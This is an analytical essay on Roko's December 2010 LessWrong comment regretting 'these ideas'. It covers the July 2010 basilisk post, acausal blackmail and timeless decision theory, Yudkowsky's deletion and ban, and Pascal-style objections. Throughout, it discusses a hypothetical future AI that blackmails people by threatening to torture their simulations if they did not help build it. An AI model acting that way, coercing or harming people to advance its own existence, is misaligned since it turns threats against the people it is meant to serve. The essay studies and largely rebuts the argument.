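# Roko's statement "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas"

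## What happened on LessWrong before Roko wrote the line?

Roko Mijic, known as Roko, wrote "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas" in a comment on the online forum LessWrong in December 2010. Some months earlier, those ideas had led him to the argument now called Roko's basilisk, which holds that a future, otherwise benevolent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not do all they could to bring it about. The basilisk of legend kills whoever looks at it, and the argument likewise threatens only people who have come across it. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* (2021), a LessWrong user first used the name in February 2011, and until then readers spoke of "the Forbidden Post".

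### LessWrong and SIAI in 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on reasoning and AI. His organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI was named after the singularity, the expected point at which AI surpasses humans and transforms the world. It relied largely on donations and aimed to ensure that the first such AI would be "Friendly", meaning that it would preserve what humans value.

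Many people on the forum believed that little else mattered as much as preventing an unfriendly AI, which might end the human species, and SIAI was one of very few groups working on this. One SIAI talk included an estimate that donations saved about eight lives per dollar, though Anna Salamon, an SIAI researcher, wrote in 2014 that she would not call the calculation robust. For a reader who accepted anything like that figure, spending money on a holiday instead of donating it meant saving fewer lives.

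Roko was an established member of this circle. RationalWiki, which is critical of LessWrong, describes him as a respected and prolific poster, and he was an intern at SIAI that July.

### The two posts of July 2010

On 22 July 2010 Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, an essay about what generous people lose in private life. He borrowed its main idea from public choice theory, the economic study of politics. In that theory, a small group with a lot at stake tends to defeat a large group whose members each have little at stake. Roko argued that someone who gives most of their time and money to an efficient charity takes something from a few people close to them (friends, partners, children) and spreads it thinly over billions of strangers, who never notice, while the people close to them retaliate.

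As evidence, Roko wrote that his relations with his family had worsened, that friends pressured him and thought him weird, and that believing in a danger which only a select group understands "makes you feel like you are in a cult". He also cited experiments in which romantic cues made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private, though he granted that each counted for only a little. He also mentioned an important figure in the movement whose partner wanted them to be less involved. RationalWiki's editors retell this as partners threatening to leave donors who gave away too much money, but they concede in a note that Roko's text does not mention money at that point.

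Funding was a touchy subject in the comments under the post. One reader saw no need for SIAI, since Yudkowsky could have worked out his ideas and published them online while holding a day job. Yudkowsky replied that he could not do two jobs well and that the suggestion insulted him. The reader apologised, but asked what people would have thought if Einstein had quit his job as a patent clerk to set up a "Relativity Foundation" that went ten years without publishing new rigorous results.

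The next day Roko posted *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. The trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length on the site. On that view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If the buyer has firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research, one version of the buyer becomes an enormous donor, while the others lose the price of a ticket. A commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, and he replied "sure".

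The post became notorious for the second burden that the ticket was supposed to lift. Roko wrote that donors might have to fear the Friendly AI itself, as well as the displeasure of friends and partners.

### The argument step by step

Roko had in mind the AI that SIAI then hoped for, built on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, arguing that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He has since called the proposal obsolete from the year he published it, but people at SIAI and on LessWrong still discussed it as a current plan in 2010.

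Roko's argument also depends on an unusual theory of choice. On the standard theory, an agent should consider only what its action will cause. Suppose two exact copies of one person play a game in which each receives $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $15 and the other gets nothing. On the standard theory both copies defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But the copies must make the same choice, so they can only receive $10 each or $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, they should cooperate, even though neither can influence the other.

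Roko applied this reasoning to agents that exist at different times. If a person can accurately predict a future AI, the two are related somewhat like the two copies. The AI can then treat its policy as affecting what the person does, even though the person acted long before. A threat made this way is called acausal blackmail. It works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no message or physical influence passing between them.

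1. An AI built on CEV would save many lives. About 150,000 people die every day, so it would prefer to have come into existence sooner.
2. It cannot reach into the past, but it could adopt a policy of punishing people who knew about the danger to humanity and gave too little to avert it. It might carry out the punishment on simulations of them.
3. People who predict this policy will want to avoid the punishment, so they give more and the AI arrives earlier.
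4. The policy can move only people who are able to predict it. Those who never heard of the problem are safe, and those who have thought about the punishment itself are the most exposed.

Roko concluded that the world after a successful singularity might be pleasant for most people but "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". He used "risk reducers" to mean people who work or donate to prevent human extinction, and he suggested that the least generous half of them might suffer. He called this unjust and said it was the sort of injustice a utilitarian would commit. The fourth step upset his readers because it made the post itself dangerous to anyone who finished it.

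Roko's post built partly on other people's ideas. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had posted about blackmail by AI in February and March 2010, and a researcher who had roomed with Roko in Oxford later wrote that the post used garbled versions of the researcher's own work. RationalWiki's editors report that people at SIAI were already discussing something like the basilisk that July. Roko wrote in the post that one person at SIAI had worried about such punishment to the point of "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted that passage in his reply, and some later readers have mistaken it for Yudkowsky's own account.

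### An objection to CEV

Roko argued that nobody should build an AI based on CEV, because it would punish people who had given too little. Many retellings instead present the basilisk as a way to raise money for SIAI by threatening that the AI will torture people who don't give. Rob Bensinger corrected this in a LessWrong post in October 2015. A fundraiser would have claimed that such an AI was coming and that everyone should therefore donate.

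Bensinger's best evidence is an exchange in the comments on the 23 July post. A commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to make a mob storm SIAI's gates than to bring in more donations. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," and proposed replacing CEV with something that could not use negative incentives on people who work to reduce the risk. Bensinger also pointed out that the sites that call the basilisk a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it that way.

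That settles which way Roko was arguing, but his post was not purely a critique. He also offered donors a cheap way to satisfy the AI he was warning against, and this lottery scheme makes sense only for someone who takes the threat at least somewhat seriously.

### Why the threat fails against someone who ignores it

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the main weakness. Suppose that punishing a person costs the AI 1 unit of whatever it values, that the person's help is worth 100, and that the person gives in to the threat with probability p. If the person gives in, the AI gains 100 and has nobody to punish. If the person refuses, the AI must carry out the punishment and loses 1. The policy is therefore worth

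100p − (1 − p).

For someone who never gives in, p is 0 and the policy is worth −1, so the AI does better by not threatening that person. With these numbers the policy breaks even when p is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so a person who wavers could still be worth threatening. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky likewise advised ignoring all acausal blackmail, while accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides. He admitted that nobody had yet formally proved that this was the right rule.

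The argument also has a problem with timing. Once the AI exists, the person has already helped or not, so punishing them changes nothing and lowers the AI's payoff by 1. An AI that makes its decision at that point using standard decision theory would not punish. One that follows timeless decision theory might in principle stick to its policy of punishing, which is why the argument arose on LessWrong and could hardly have arisen elsewhere.

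Even such an AI would do best by bluffing. If people believe the threat and the AI never carries it out, the AI gains 100p and loses nothing. To tell a sincere threat from a bluff, the person in 2010 would have to know the AI's workings in great detail. Yudkowsky made this point on Reddit in 2014, writing that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge" to set themselves up for such blackmail, even on purpose. He also rejected the premise about CEV, because torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values and an AI that acted on those values would not use them. He put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for failing to help it at about zero. Other critics, later including Roko, have objected that it is just as easy to imagine rival AIs with opposite demands.

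### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky set out little of this reasoning calmly in July 2010. In his comment under the post, he told Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", and went on partly in capital letters. He wrote that thinking about a distant blackmailer in sufficient detail is the only thing that gives it a motive to follow through, and that Roko had done this in public to sound clever. He announced that he would ban the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving future superintelligences such a motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough detail for the threat to work, and he was not sure that he did himself.

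According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours of Roko's posting. In his notice, he claimed "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and said that this would justify removal even if every idea in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". The number of readers who suffered is hard to establish. A 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community asked about anxiety over the basilisk. Of 1,606 people who answered, 142 said they had felt some and another 189 said they had, but only because they worry about everything. The respondents were self-selected, so these figures are weak evidence about readers in general.

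The ban on discussing the topic lasted until October 2015, and it backfired. Many of the refutations were in the deleted comments, so worried readers could no longer read them, and some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. Outsiders took the deletion as proof that LessWrong believed the argument, although most commenters there had rejected it.

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had shouted because he was shocked. Roko, he wrote, thought he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who had it, and "had promptly posted it to the public Internet". Yudkowsky had never believed Roko's version, but he feared that some unknown variant might work. He regarded all such ideas as information hazards, true information that can cause harm by being known or spread. He thought nobody stood to gain from reading them, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He called the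 shouting foolish and the deletion a huge mistake.

Yudkowsky gave this account years later, after the affair had embarrassed him, but it fits what he wrote at the time reasonably well. In his 2010 comment, he was alarmed by this kind of idea but doubted that anyone could make it work. He did not clearly say that Roko was wrong about CEV, which he has since acknowledged was a mistake.

### Roko's departure

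Yudkowsky deleted one of Roko's posts and the discussion beneath it, but he did not ban Roko. Bensinger wrote in 2015 that Yudkowsky had banned him, then corrected the text after a reader objected that Roko had deleted his own account shortly after the affair.

A comment in LessWrong's open thread for July 2010, a page for general conversation, confirms that Roko removed the rest of his contributions himself. The user who wrote it asked for the banned post back and said of Roko, "I don't blame him for removing all of his contributions". Someone had apparently complained that Roko's deletions disrupted the record and made other people's comments unavailable, and the same user made that complaint about Yudkowsky. Another participant said he had a backup of everything Roko had written on the site. The text of *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* and its comments are still readable.

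According to the thread, Roko left right after the deletion, in the summer of 2010, though it does not give the exact day. His posts and comments were already gone when he came back briefly that December and wrote that he wished he had never learned about the ideas.

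## What exactly did Roko write, and how has it been retold?

The famous sentence comes from the middle of a longer comment Roko wrote on 9 December 2010 under a LessWrong post about research careers. He was telling another user to stop wanting to discuss the banned argument, and gave his own regret as one of the reasons.

### A thread about careers

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer in Finland, asked in *Best career models for doing research?* (2010) how someone who hoped to save the world through research should earn a living. Sotala was considering spending one week a month on freelance journalism and three on research. Roko joined the comments under a new account, Formallyknownasroko. A reference in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives the account name and the date of 9 December. Both are consistent with the thread, where another user quotes an earlier comment by the same account with its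 header, dated 7 December.

Some of what Roko wrote there in December was about careers, and it still relied on the ideas he wished he had never learned. When someone suggested making money first and then founding a research institute, he objected that the delay would mean a large loss. He assumed that the singularity was 100 years away and that the chance of a good outcome fell steadily the later the work began. With 80 billion galaxies at stake and about 3.2 billion seconds in a century, each second of delay loses about 25 galaxies. He later conceded that many of those galaxies are out of reach and that the figure should probably be ten times smaller.

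Another of his remarks started a quarrel in the thread. He mentioned that a senior member of SIAI had once criticised him for being unwilling, even in theory, to undergo torture for the cause. Another user told him privately that the remark didn't help SIAI, and he deleted it. A user called waitingforgodel, who had kept a copy, reposted it and suspected that SIAI was behind the deletion. Carl Shulman, the researcher who had roomed with Roko in Oxford, explained that they had been discussing thought experiments and that he had been criticising Roko for overstating his altruism. Roko confirmed that nobody had asked him to delete anything. He wrote that he wanted everyone to drop the subject so that he could finish a competition on efficient charity and get on with life away from the internet.

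The users kept discussing it and also argued about the July ban. Waitingforgodel had threatened to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 per cent whenever a moderator censored a post, and now reported emailing a right-wing blogger to do so. Yudkowsky answered that SIAI "does not negotiate with terrorists". He also wrote in the thread that Roko's July post had been wrong, since a correctly programmed Friendly AI should not be a threat, but he kept deleting comments that described the argument.

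Roko agreed with Yudkowsky that the July post should stay out of public view, so he saw its removal as an author exercising his right to retract, not as censorship. When someone objected that Yudkowsky was also deleting other people's comments, Roko replied that after careful thought he had decided he should not have posted the material, and that comments which existed only because of his post went against that decision. He compared the idea to a virus that people want to catch until they have caught it. He and Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the site, had both reached this opinion once they knew the full reasoning.

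A user called XiXiDu, who had obtained the banned material, considered the danger far too improbable to matter and reported that everyone XiXiDu had sent a copy had laughed. Another commenter protested that explaining the idea to people did them about as much good as slashing their tyres. XiXiDu answered that the threat was no more probable than fiction and that people might get over it if they could talk about it. XiXiDu then offered to shut up, but added that Roko had helped start the discussion. Roko replied with the December comment.

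### The comment from beginning to end

He begins by appealing to other people's judgement. He writes that three smart people think it is a bad idea to spread the argument, and that two of them "initially thought it was OK to spread it". He does not name them. Judging by his earlier comment, they were probably Yudkowsky, Nesov and Roko himself, with Roko and Nesov being the two who had changed their minds. However, one reader in the thread named Yudkowsky, Roko and a user called Alicorn.

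This is weak evidence. People who change their minds against their first inclination deserve some attention, but these three were in touch with one another and were not independent judges. XiXiDu retorted that plenty of smart people hold idiotic beliefs. Another user pointed out that the thread contained many more than three smart people, most of whom thought the censorship was wrong.

Roko then writes, "Furthermore, I would add that I wish I had never learned about any of ..." He offers his own experience as a second reason for XiXiDu to leave the subject alone. In the next sentence, he wishes he had never come across "the initial link on the internet" that made him think about transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits) and, through it, the singularity. So "these ideas" refers to much more than the basilisk.

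He also wishes "very strongly" that he had never acquired "the tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm". He writes that a moment of inattention, carelessness or stupidity is enough to do the damage. He accepts that all this has to be multiplied by a small probability, though "not a very small one, mind you", and suggests something like 1/500. He does not say which event has that probability.

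Roko ends the comment by warning readers that if this is not enough to stop them wanting to know more, "then you deserve what you get".

Readers of the thread reacted to such warnings differently. One was glad the original posts were gone, because the alarm of people like Yudkowsky and Roko would otherwise have made it tempting to go back and work out the argument. This reader had decided not to think about it at length. Another claimed to have already "stared the basilisk in the eyes", and to have done so only because of the ban.

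### What the line loses on its own

In the comment, Roko apologises to nobody and is rude to the people he is warning. He blames himself for what he might do to his own mind, but does not mention the readers whom the July post had upset. Someone who reads only the eleven famous words cannot tell whom he was addressing, and may easily take them for a public confession or an apology.

The short version also changes what the regret is about. Roko is known for the basilisk, so readers will assume that "these ideas" means the basilisk, and only the sentence about the link corrects this. Without the figure of 1/500, the line could also come from a man who no longer believed in the danger and only regretted the fuss. Roko thought in December that the danger was real enough to justify keeping other people away from it.

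### RationalWiki's two versions

RationalWiki uses the line twice. In the March 2021 version of its article, the line is the last of three epigraphs, signed "Roko", with no date or source. The other two are the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that the smartest AI researchers he knows consider the scaremongering lunacy, and a joke comparing the basilisk to The Game, which a player loses by thinking about it. Roko's line is quoted accurately, but after the other two it looks like another comment on the basilisk, and a reader would have no reason to think of transhumanism.

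The second use is much better. In the body of the article, the editors quote the whole middle paragraph, from "Furthermore" to the figure of 1/500, and in a reference they identify the account, the thread and the date. They also put the events in the right order, with Roko leaving after the deletion and coming back "in passing a few months later". He wrote the December comment about four and a half months after the July post. His visit was brief, but "in passing" understates it, since he posted repeatedly over at least two days and was running a competition.

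Their quotation leaves out the opening about the three people and the closing warning, so readers don't learn that Roko was defending the removal of his own post. This is a serious omission because the article's editors call the affair a "spectacular failure at community management", and Roko's support for the removal counts against that view. It also complicates the usual account, in which Yudkowsky silenced Roko and Roko resented it, though his support does not make the ban wise, as many people in the thread told him.

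The editors also summarise the regret as being about "all the LessWrong ideas" that led Roko to the basilisk, but his comment does not mention LessWrong. The summary is a fair guess about the decision theory, which he had learned largely from Yudkowsky and his circle. Roko himself traces his trouble to a link somewhere on the internet and to transhumanism, which is older than the site. RationalWiki's article also traces one idea behind the basilisk, that a perfect copy of a person is that person, to a 1990s mailing list. Some retellings go further and say Roko blamed LessWrong itself, which the comment does not support.

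### A fuller quotation with the wrong introduction

James Felton's *Roko's Basilisk*, which the science news site IFLScience published in March 2025, quotes nearly all of Roko's comment, including the opening about the three people and the closing warning. Roko wrote the warning to keep people away, but the article also prints it in full under the headline to draw readers in. Felton omits only the word "Furthermore", which makes it slightly harder to see that the regret was a supporting argument.

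Felton introduces the quotation by writing that Roko "went on to regret posting about the basilisk". This is true, because Roko wrote elsewhere in the careers thread that he had decided he should not have posted the material. But the quotation doesn't show it, because it expresses regret about having learned the ideas, which Roko could have felt even if he had never posted anything.

Felton also gives no date and does not mention the thread, so Roko seems to be speaking just after the deletion. He credits Yudkowsky with the sentence about someone at SIAI having "terrible nightmares", but Yudkowsky was quoting Roko's post. This mistake matters because it makes the founder of the site the source of the claim that the idea was already hurting people. RationalWiki's editors attribute the sentence correctly. Felton is also inconsistent about the ban, which lasted more than five years. He first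 calls it brief and later writes that it went on for several years.

### Why it was not a farewell

Roko wrote the line after he had left and come back, though retellings that go straight from the deletion to the regret can make it seem like a parting remark. He left that summer, and by 9 December he was posting again under a new name. Someone in the careers thread remarked that Roko was now "out of self-imposed exile" and that it was about time to let the matter drop. The line was one reply among more than 850 comments on somebody else's question about jobs, although some accounts describe it as a separate post.

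Roko came closest to saying goodbye in that thread when he wrote about finishing the competition and getting on with life elsewhere. This was in a different comment, about the quarrel over his deleted remark, and he did not mention the basilisk there. In the December comment, he did not say he was leaving.

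## What did Roko regret, and did he believe the threat?

Roko had a reason to make the deleted idea sound dangerous in his December comment, because he was arguing that it should stay secret. But he also wished he had never come across transhumanism, which XiXiDu already knew about and nobody was trying to hide. Roko's other comments in the thread help distinguish what he feared from what he was simply tired of.

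### The quarrel over secrecy

Supporters of the ban could not explain the danger without spreading the idea. One of them wrote in *Best career models for doing research?* that anyone who understands why the idea is dangerous already knows it, and can no longer choose whether to learn it. Supporters therefore had to ask for trust, which was poorly received on a forum devoted to reasoning.

One user defended the ban with a general argument that didn't depend on the details of the post. Censorship is usually bad, this user wrote, because censors tend to hide either facts that would weaken them politically or instructions for doing things they dislike, and the July post was neither. The user argued that if the post was false it deserved no protection, and if it was true no informed person would want to see it, so spreading it was wrong either way. Other readers soon pointed out that the ban also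 covered conversations about why the post was false, and that it is useful to know why a tempting argument fails. Someone added that the same test would make it fine to censor most fiction. The first user conceded that the argument needed a further condition.

Another reader, who had seen the post, called it "wrong like an invalid logic proof is wrong" and worried that silence would let the same errors spread. A supporter of the ban answered with a false proof that 1 equals 2, which hides a division by zero. Someone who rejects that proof because they think letters cannot stand for numbers has reached the right conclusion without finding the mistake. The supporter thought that people who dismissed the July post as something nobody would believe were also right without having found the mistake.

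One user also suggested that an editor could publish a rough description of what to avoid, explain the reasons as far as possible, and move the discussion to a private list that people could ask to join. Another user mentioned Dan Kaminsky, who in 2008 found a serious flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. He quietly gathered a group to fix it. The flaw leaked early, but the group believed the delay had reduced the damage. Kaminsky needed secrecy only until the repair was ready, whereas the LessWrong ban had no end date.

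When a user suggested discussing the idea openly before somebody took it seriously enough to build it, Roko argued for secrecy, replying, "The costs are very big. Benefits marginal." In another comment, which is probably also his, the writer argues that knowing about a bad thing helps only if you can do something about it. People who know nothing will probably share in whatever good the others achieve, and they avoid the risk of drawing attention to themselves. Nesov apparently doubted that doing nothing was the best strategy, and the writer wished good luck to anyone who wanted to be "the first monkey shot into space". In July, Roko had complained that altruists bear the burden while strangers get the benefits. If the December comment is his, he had come to think that the strangers were better off.

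### What Shulman thought of the July post

Carl Shulman was the former roommate whose work, by his own account, Roko had garbled in the July post, so he knew the theory behind it better than most people in the thread. He had been doing that work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and had discussed it with Roko while trying to solve difficult parts of the problem. Waitingforgodel asked him what he thought of the deletion.

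Roko thought there were fairly good reasons to believe the information had negative expected value for the overwhelming majority of people who came across it. He meant that it carried a small probability of a large harm, and he warned that this estimate was "unstable in the face of new info". He also wrote that Yudkowsky's worry was older and more general than the case of a badly designed Friendly AI.

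Even so, Shulman called the deletion a mistake, because it caused alarm and led more people to read and think about the material than if the post had stayed up. He said Yudkowsky recognised this too, but another user thought Yudkowsky meant only that it would have been better to have Roko remove the post privately. Shulman considered the continuing deletion of comments fairly futile. He offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, apart from things like spam and threats.

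Shulman's answer makes Roko's alarm look less eccentric, since Shulman had worked on the underlying problem and also thought the idea was probably harmful to know. But the support is limited, because he belonged to the same small circle as Roko, gave no probability, and did not say that the version Roko had posted was correct.

### Five years of learning

Near the start of the thread, someone, almost certainly Roko, told XiXiDu that five years of learning had not been worth it. He had gone to SIAI and Oxford to find out more, and he distinguished "the censored knowledge" from other knowledge that nobody had censored because he had never posted it.

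Roko wrote bitterly that he had come to see most people as irrational, hypocritical and selfish, and that they punish anyone who tells them so. In his view, a person who tries to improve the world bears the whole burden, receives a tiny part of the value if it works, and will almost certainly fail. He also called the future "an impending train wreck". When someone asked why it had taken him five years to learn this, he answered that details can change a conclusion, and that he had been too nerdy to find the points about human nature obvious.

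Almost none of this complaint depends on the basilisk. If Roko had been convinced that no AI would ever punish anyone, he could still have complained about the wasted years, the selfishness and the poor odds. *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* makes the same complaint, but with more hope. In the December comment, he traces his trouble to the link that first made him think about transhumanism, which suggests that he regretted a whole way of looking at the world.

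Shulman described a pattern that fits Roko's case, in which some people come to see themselves as motivated mainly by helping others and try to put altruism far ahead of their own needs and relationships. Their other motives gradually outweigh their altruism, and they become exhausted or disillusioned and do less good than they would have with a more balanced life. Shulman was explaining why he had criticised Roko's talk of saving the world, so he presumably thought Roko was at risk of this, though he did not say that it had happened.

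The comment about the five years was also a warning. Roko told XiXiDu that even he had not been trusted with some of the knowledge. He thought the people who had it were right to withhold it, because an altruist would expect releasing it to do much more harm than good.

### What the 1/500 measures

In the December comment, Roko multiplied the harm he might do to himself by roughly 1/500, and LessWrong readers would have recognised this way of thinking. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* describes LessWrong's habit of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous outcomes and taking the answer seriously, under the slogan "shut up and multiply".

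Some invented numbers show why 1/500 would worry such a reader. Suppose the harm rates 1,000,000 on some scale, and satisfying one's curiosity about the post is worth 100. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 1/500 = 2,000,

which is twenty times what the reader gains. The two sides balance at a probability of 1/10,000. Someone who thought the threat no likelier than fiction, as XiXiDu did, might put it at one in a billion. The expected loss would then be 0.001 and there would be no reason to look away. Much of the quarrel between XiXiDu and Roko comes down to this difference, although XiXiDu also believed that opposing ideas outweighed whatever probability was left.

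Roko had good reason to insist that the probability was "not a very small one". If an imagined harm is large enough, a person can justify any sacrifice to avoid it, even when its probability is as low as one in a trillion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Shulman wrote that neither he nor Roko was keen on huge sacrifices in such cases. By choosing 1/500, Roko presumably meant that this danger was likely enough to deserve an ordinary calculation.

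Roko didn't say what the 1/500 probability refers to, though. The grammar suggests he meant the chance of self-harm, where a careless thought ends in disaster for the person who has it. He could also have meant the chance that acausal blackmail works at all, or the chance that an AI, once built, would carry out the punishment.

The expected loss depends on which meaning is used. Suppose there is a 1/10 chance that someone builds the right kind of AI. If 1/500 is the overall risk, the expected loss in the example stays at 2,000. If 1/500 is only the risk once the AI exists, the overall risk falls to 1/5,000 and the expected loss to 200. Someone deciding whether to read the post needs to know how much reading it would add to the overall risk, rather than the overall risk itself.

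Roko didn't explain how he got "1/500 type numbers", which sounds like a rough guess at the order of magnitude. It would be wrong to quote it as his estimate of the probability that the basilisk is real.

### Did he fear punishment?

The 1/500 figure is still the best evidence that Roko feared something beyond his own distress. He was writing about potential harm, and he would not have needed to multiply distress he already felt by 1/500. XiXiDu thought otherwise and told him that he was already harming himself through "self-inflicted psychological stress", quoting the Roman philosopher Seneca on how people suffer more from their opinions than from reality.

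His remark about inattention suggests the same thing. It makes good sense if he accepted Yudkowsky's warning that thinking about a blackmailer in enough detail gives it a motive to act, since a person could then cause the harm just by letting their thoughts wander. Shulman's account of their conversations in Oxford adds a small clue. When the two compared how bad they found different fates, Shulman feared death most, while Roko gave relatively more weight to humiliation and to torture, which is what the basilisk threatens.

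It is harder to show that in December he still feared the AI he had described in July. On 24 July he had asked for a public commitment that CEV would not use negative incentives in this case. In the careers thread, someone who again appears to be Roko wrote of receiving and believing private assurances that SIAI would make significant efforts "not to do nasty things". The same writer expected "a big kick in the teeth from reality" instead. Someone who thinks humanity will probably fail to build a Friendly AI has less reason to fear one that punishes its reluctant donors.

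Roko may have been thinking of other AIs, which SIAI's promises would not bind. That would fit the more general worry Shulman attributed to Yudkowsky. But Roko named no punisher in the December comment, so this is a guess. What he wrote supports the narrower conclusion that he believed there was a real but fairly small chance that certain thoughts could bring serious harm on the person who had them.

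### Was he only trying to scare XiXiDu off?

The comment was certainly meant as a warning, and someone in his position might exaggerate. But if Roko had only wanted to frighten XiXiDu, he could have picked a more frightening number than 1/500, or left the number out. He had also held to his view even when it meant supporting the removal of his own post and being told that he was wrong. The sentence about the link does nothing to keep a reader away from the basilisk, so it reads like something he felt.

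Regret alone would be much weaker evidence that Roko believed the threat. Another user in the thread also wished never to have read about the idea and was glad that LessWrong discouraged discussion of it, yet saw only a "tiny probability" that the scenario would ever happen. A third found the idea "silly at best" but wanted it kept off LessWrong because it had hurt people. Both could want less discussion of the threat without believing it. Roko, unlike them, treated the probability as large enough to matter.

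### How common was his distress?

Roko wrote in the thread as though everyone who learned the idea wished they hadn't. That was untrue of XiXiDu and of the reader who found the argument interesting but wrong on several levels. Rob Bensinger's post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* describes a similar split in July, when other users rejected Roko's argument as a reason either to oppose or to support work on AI safety.

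The only figures on anxiety over the basilisk come from the 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. About one in five respondents reported such anxiety, and more than half of those said it was only because they worry about everything. That is a large minority for an argument that most people on the site rejected.

Self-selection could bias the figures in either direction. People whom the basilisk had driven off LessWrong were unlikely to fill in the survey, but regular readers knew the decision theory that makes the threat seem possible, so they were probably more exposed to it than the general public. The answers also came six years after the July post and did not distinguish brief unease from months of dread, so they cannot show whether anyone else felt as strongly as Roko did.

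They also don't show how many people believed the argument. RationalWiki's editors write that some people suffered serious distress even when they were fairly sure that the problem was silly. The article adds that many of these people seemed to think that a perfect copy of a person is that person. Someone who holds that view would see the torture of their simulation as a threat to themselves. Without that view, the threat is much weaker, because the AI would be hurting somebody else.

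## What has Roko said about the basilisk since?

People updating the story often write that Roko now considers the basilisk misunderstood and no real threat. No known statement of his supports the claim that he considers it misunderstood. The claim that he sees no real threat is based on a 2020 tweet that only partly supports it.

The complaint about misunderstanding comes from Rob Bensinger's LessWrong post of October 2015, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. Bensinger was writing about points he saw people omit or misunderstand online, and he spoke for himself. Roko could fairly have made the same complaint, since many retellings turn his argument against CEV into an appeal for donations, but there is no sign that he did.

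### The 2020 tweet

In a 2020 tweet, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the same objection defeats both. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* reports this in one sentence and links to the tweet without quoting it, so the paraphrase may leave out qualifications Roko made.

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician, argued that it is prudent to believe in God even without proof. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that if God exists, Christians receive an eternity of bliss and everyone else an eternity of punishment, while if God doesn't exist, Christians have wasted some hours on prayer and church services. Eternity outweighs any number of wasted hours, so belief looks like the better bet even if God's existence is improbable.

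The usual reply is the "many gods" objection. Other religions also promise bliss to their own believers and punishment to the rest, so a person who becomes a Christian to avoid one hell may end up in another. There might even be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Pascal's argument seems to work only because he considers just Christianity and atheism.

The basilisk has the same structure, with donations in place of belief. Suppose someone in 2010 considers two possible AIs. A would punish people who did not donate towards building it, and B would punish people who did. The person puts the chance of each at 1 in 1,000 and rates either punishment at 50,000 units of harm. Donating would cost 10 units. Someone who refuses to donate risks punishment by A, with an expected loss of

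50,000 × 1/1,000 = 50.

Someone who donates risks punishment by B, which also comes to 50, and loses the 10 units. The two threats cancel, so the person may as well keep the money.

In Roth's (2022) short story *Roko’s Wager*, a basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped to create it, because they brought it "into this world of boredom and pain". The developers had thought they were doing its bidding.

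### When the threats cancel

The objection works only if B is nearly as likely as A. Write p for the probability of A, q for the probability of B, H for the harm of either punishment and c for the cost of donating. Fear of punishment gives a reason to donate only if

(p − q) × H > c.

With the numbers above, p must exceed q by more than 1 in 5,000 for A's threat to work. If B has a chance of 1 in 1,100, the expected loss from donating is about 55, counting the donation itself, and refusing is still better at 50. If B has a chance of 1 in 2,000, the expected loss from donating is 35 and A's threat works again. Pascal's version is more sensitive to small differences in probability, because he made the stakes infinite and any difference outweighs a finite sacrifice. The basilisk's punishment is very large but finite, so the two probabilities need only be close for the threat to fail.

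A commenter in *Could Roko's basilisk acasually bargain with a paperclip* observed that all arguments like Pascal's are extremely sensitive to the relative sizes of very small probabilities for which there is little evidence. So nobody can show that A is likelier than B by the necessary margin, or that the two are about equally likely.

RationalWiki's editors see no reason to consider one such AI much more likely than another, because so many kinds of superintelligence are possible. That is persuasive for a reader with no view about which AI people will build. But many LessWrong readers in 2010 had a view, since they knew SIAI's plans and nobody was planning an AI that would hate its own creators. A might have seemed considerably more likely to them than an AI like Roth's.

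A rival with plans of its own is a better candidate for B, because it would gain by frightening people away from A, just as A gains by frightening them into donating. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original July 2010 discussion, ten years before Roko's tweet, that one could imagine an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko had imagined his.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person facing Pascal's wager may ignore rival religions. Some of Pascal's defenders say that exotic or bizarre religions don't count. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* rejects their reasons as unsatisfying but argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion except one. A Jewish Pascal and a Muslim Pascal could then each face a different wager from the Christian one. A LessWrong reader who took only SIAI's AI seriously would be in a similar position. But ignoring B would not make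 B less likely, so the paper's argument would at most excuse the reader's fear without justifying it.

### How much the tweet concedes

The "many gods" objection removes the reason to obey the AI but not the danger. In the example, there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that A would punish a person who refuses, and the same chance that B would punish a person who donates. Someone frightened of torture might find little comfort in learning that no choice would make it less likely.

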